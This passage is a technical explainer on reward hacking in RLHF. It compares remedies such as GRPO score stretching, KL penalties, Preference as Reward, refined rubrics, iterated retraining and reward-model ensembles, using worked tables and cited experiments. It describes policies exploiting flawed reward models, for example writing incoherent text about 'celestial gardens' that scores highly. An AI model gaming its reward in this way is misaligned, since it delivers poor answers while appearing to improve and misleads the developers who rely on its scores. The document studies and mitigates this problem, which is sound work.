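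$$\max_z \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i, \qquad M \ge z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_n \ge m$$

The mean stays the same, and no answer moves above one that scored higher. The solution can't contain two different scores strictly between $m$ and $M$, because moving them apart would raise the variance without changing the mean. The top answers therefore move to $M$ and the bottom ones to $m$, with at most one value in between.

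Suppose a reward model scores four equally weighted answers from 0 to 1, and wrongly ranks a flawed answer first and the best answer third.

| Answer | Original score | New score | Original GRPO advantage | New GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.7 | 1 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Best | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0 | −1.60 | −1 |

The variance rises from 0.035 to 0.25. The standard deviation of the scores limits the size of the gradient, so an algorithm that uses raw rewards can now learn faster. But it will also learn the mistake faster, because the flawed answer's lead over the best one has grown from 0.2 to 1.

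Under GRPO, normalisation cancels the increase in variance, so any benefit must come from the new shape of the scores. In this example, the new shape is harmful because training now pushes the policy away from the best answer.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless tested the method with GRPO. They trained Pythia models against two open reward models, sampling eight answers per group and using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The gold reward, averaged over four runs, rose faster with the adjusted scores during one pass through the prompts. They plot the gains but don't give numbers. The extra computation is negligible, since adjusting 10,000 scores took about one second.

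The result suggests that these reward models ranked answers well enough early in training. It doesn't show whether they still did so later, when the policy may have found the reward models' errors, and Yang and colleagues leave robustness to noisy rewards for future work. Filtering prompts by reward variance and using Pref-GRPO's win rates have a similar limitation, because both still rely on a model's judgement of which answer is better.

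### Limiting how far the policy can go

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model can score reliably. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO. When they raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell, but a separate judge preferred the policy's answers more often.

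The KL penalty can also hold back real improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had to raise the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.2 to stop a policy from over-optimising a single reward model, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold reward. The penalty may fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Early stopping avoids the choice of $\beta$, but someone has to decide when to stop. Fu and colleagues make this easier with a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the raw score with

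$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{k})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}^{1},\dots,y_{\text{ref}}^{K}$ are answers from the reference policy to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer beats a reference answer. The subtraction removes any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, so the extra cost is small.

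| Lead over the reference answer, in raw points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Gain from one more raw point | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

PAR deliberately compresses high scores. If every answer scores 4 to 6 points above the reference, their PAR rewards all lie within 0.016 of one another, whatever their quality. Low variance in the PAR reward can therefore result from this compression, so raw scores are better for comparing the spread between runs.

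The case for compressing high rewards rests on a calibration test. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference probabilities with how often DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, preferred the policy's answers to the supervised model's. The two matched fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, but above that, higher scores were a poor guide to the judged win rate. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 raw reward points, so much of the reward a policy gains beyond that lead may not reflect better answers.

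They also compared PAR with other ways of changing the reward, again using Gemma2-2B and PPO. After one pass through the training prompts, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
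| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Standardising the scores changed their spread but didn't prevent exploitation of the reward model. The policy trained on raw scores learned to write incoherent text full of impressive words. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced phrases about "celestial gardens" and "cosmic threads".

### Exploitation followed by collapse

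With Llama3.1-8B, plain PPO failed in two stages. From about step 1,600 to step 2,500, the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, the usual sign of exploitation. Both then collapsed until about step 4,000. With PAR, training remained stable and the win rate stayed above 60%.

Fu and colleagues attribute the instability to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward and supplies the baseline for the advantages. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and poor predictions lead to erratic updates. The second stage therefore looks like a breakdown of the training process, and it shows up even in the proxy reward. Detecting the first stage requires an evaluation other than the reward model's own score.

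Their theoretical support for this is weak. They prove that the variance of the discounted total reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but at the value they used, 0.999, that limit is one million. A simpler argument is more convincing. PAR gives each answer one reward between 0 and 1, so the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25. The KL penalty adds to the total, but only a little if $\beta$ is small.

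The explanation does fit the weaker results with GRPO, which has no critic. When Llama3.1-8B trained with GRPO, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and to about 62% with PAR. Group normalisation may be another reason, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of the compression. For example, three answers that lead the reference by 4, 5 and 6 points have normalised advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under the raw score, and −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00 under PAR.

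PAR also leaves every ranking error in place, because a higher raw score always gives a higher PAR reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to improve the win rate of the best saved version of the policy. It mainly kept the policy good for longer. The reward levelled off during that period, which they suggest using as a signal to stop training. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no lasting exploitation, and under GRPO its final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

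### Which ranking errors do the most damage

To correct the reward, it helps to know which of its errors matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study this with the exponential tilt. They assume that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and that the proxy hands out the same set of scores but gives some of them to the wrong answers. If $Q(u)$ is the true reward of the answers with proxy score $u$, the tilted policy's mean true reward is

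$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,e^{su}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{su}\,du}$$

The KL divergence is the same for every $Q$, because it depends only on the distribution of proxy scores. The weight $e^{su}$ grows so quickly that at $s = 10$, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking. The table applies the formula to some possible errors.

| Error in the proxy's ranking | Mean true reward at s = 10 | Mean true reward at s = 50 |
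|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Best and worst tenths exchanged | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, especially from failing to tell excellent answers from great ones. The table supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Confusing the best answers with one another lowers the true reward by at most 0.1, however strong the optimisation. The true reward collapses only when the proxy ranks poor answers at the top.

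Their remedy may help with both problems, since a criterion that separates two strong answers can also expose a poor one that seemed strong. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric for each prompt. In each round, a pool of answers from stronger language models is scored against the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 turns differences between the top two into new or sharper criteria. For a question about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one met.

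Zhang and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared the result with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The table shows their results on medical questions.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
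| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1, in a separate test, about which of two answers was better. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Breaking ties also raises reward variance, but here the extra variance comes from information the first rubric lacked.

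GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, so part of the improvement could reflect its preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because experts wrote its criteria. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. The method also requires answers from models stronger than the one being trained, and a language model to check every criterion. Rubric dropout needs fewer resources, but it only makes existing criteria harder to exploit.

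### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Developers can also improve a reward model by training it on the policy's current answers. In iterated RLHF, they collect comparisons of those answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again.

The example with false claims shows why new answers help. The reward model gets the most direct evidence about the claim from comparisons in which only one of the two answers makes it. If 1% of the reference policy's answers make the claim, about 20 in 1,000 comparisons do this. Once 48% of answers make it, about 500 do. But more comparisons help only if annotators recognise that the claim is false. If they still believe it, retraining will reinforce the error.

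Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

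The researchers also standardised the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions. The distributions first grew more alike during training, then became less alike at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. The difference in mean scores alone didn't capture this later change.

Two choices made a large difference:

- **Keeping all the comparisons.** Reward models trained on the data from every round did better than those trained on the latest data or on a sample of fixed size. The cost grows with each round. Over four rounds, the reward models process 10,000 prompts' worth of comparisons instead of 4,000.
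- **Restarting the policy.** Going back to the supervised model each round was the most reliable option. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model may therefore come too late for a policy that has already lost its variety.

The gold model supplied all the preference labels, so they contained no errors from annotators' blind spots. The experiment's success shows that retraining can correct errors caused by missing data, but not that it can correct errors in human judgement.

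### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another approach is to train several reward models and hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. Suppose five reward models score these answers, and the multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
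|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flawed, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but all the models overrate it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean favours the second answer over the good one, while the two more cautious rules don't. All of them favour the third.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was up to about 75%, although averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty of only 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty required with a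 single model. This requires training five reward models and running all of them on every answer.

The five models shared the same pretraining and preference data. They differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of the training examples. Such an ensemble can cancel errors that come from chance, but probably not a bias in the data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. If each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\rho$, then

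$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma_e^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

Disagreement here is the variance between the models' scores for one answer, after removing the constant that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt. As $\rho$ approaches 1, disagreement disappears, but averaging the scores no longer reduces the error. A policy that exploits a shared error can therefore produce answers on which all the reward models agree.

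Analysing the scores more cleverly also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If the true reward of each answer $y$ changed by some amount $h(y)$, positive or negative, and every model's error changed by $-h(y)$, the scores would be exactly the same. We therefore need evidence from outside the ensemble to determine which true rewards are correct.

In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors are equally large, this implies an average correlation between them of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. However, they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like an error that all the others share, so the true correlation may be lower.

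They also tested five reward models on GSM8K, where answers can be checked against known solutions. For each problem, they used the reward models' scores to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced the overstatement of quality much more clearly, by 0.107 on the researchers' scale. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly led to better choices than the mean.

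Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller models, averaging worked no better than using the newest one alone. Ensembles of larger reward models came closer to the results of retraining on all the data.

### Choosing a remedy

In a single training run, the policy may solve some prompts and exploit the reward model on others, so the choice of remedy depends on independent grades for each group of prompts.

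If the policy's answers are good but an independent evaluator still finds differences that the reward model misses, the reward needs finer distinctions, which can come from new rubric criteria or comparisons between the policy's current answers. Stretching the scores makes sense only if the small remaining differences between them still correlate with quality.

If the policy is exploiting the reward model, raising the variance is likely to worsen the problem. Developers should stop the run, keep the best saved version, and have people who can recognise the flaw compare answers with and without it. They can then retrain the reward model and restart from the reference policy or from a version that predates the exploitation. A bounded reward or a stronger KL penalty can slow a recurrence. An ensemble of reward models helps only if some of them don't share the error, which developers can check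 by scoring known examples of the exploit with each model.

If the policy has solved the task, the reward needs no correction. Training can move on to harder prompts. If engineers keep the solved prompts, they should avoid normalising rewards within groups, because doing so would magnify trivial differences in score.
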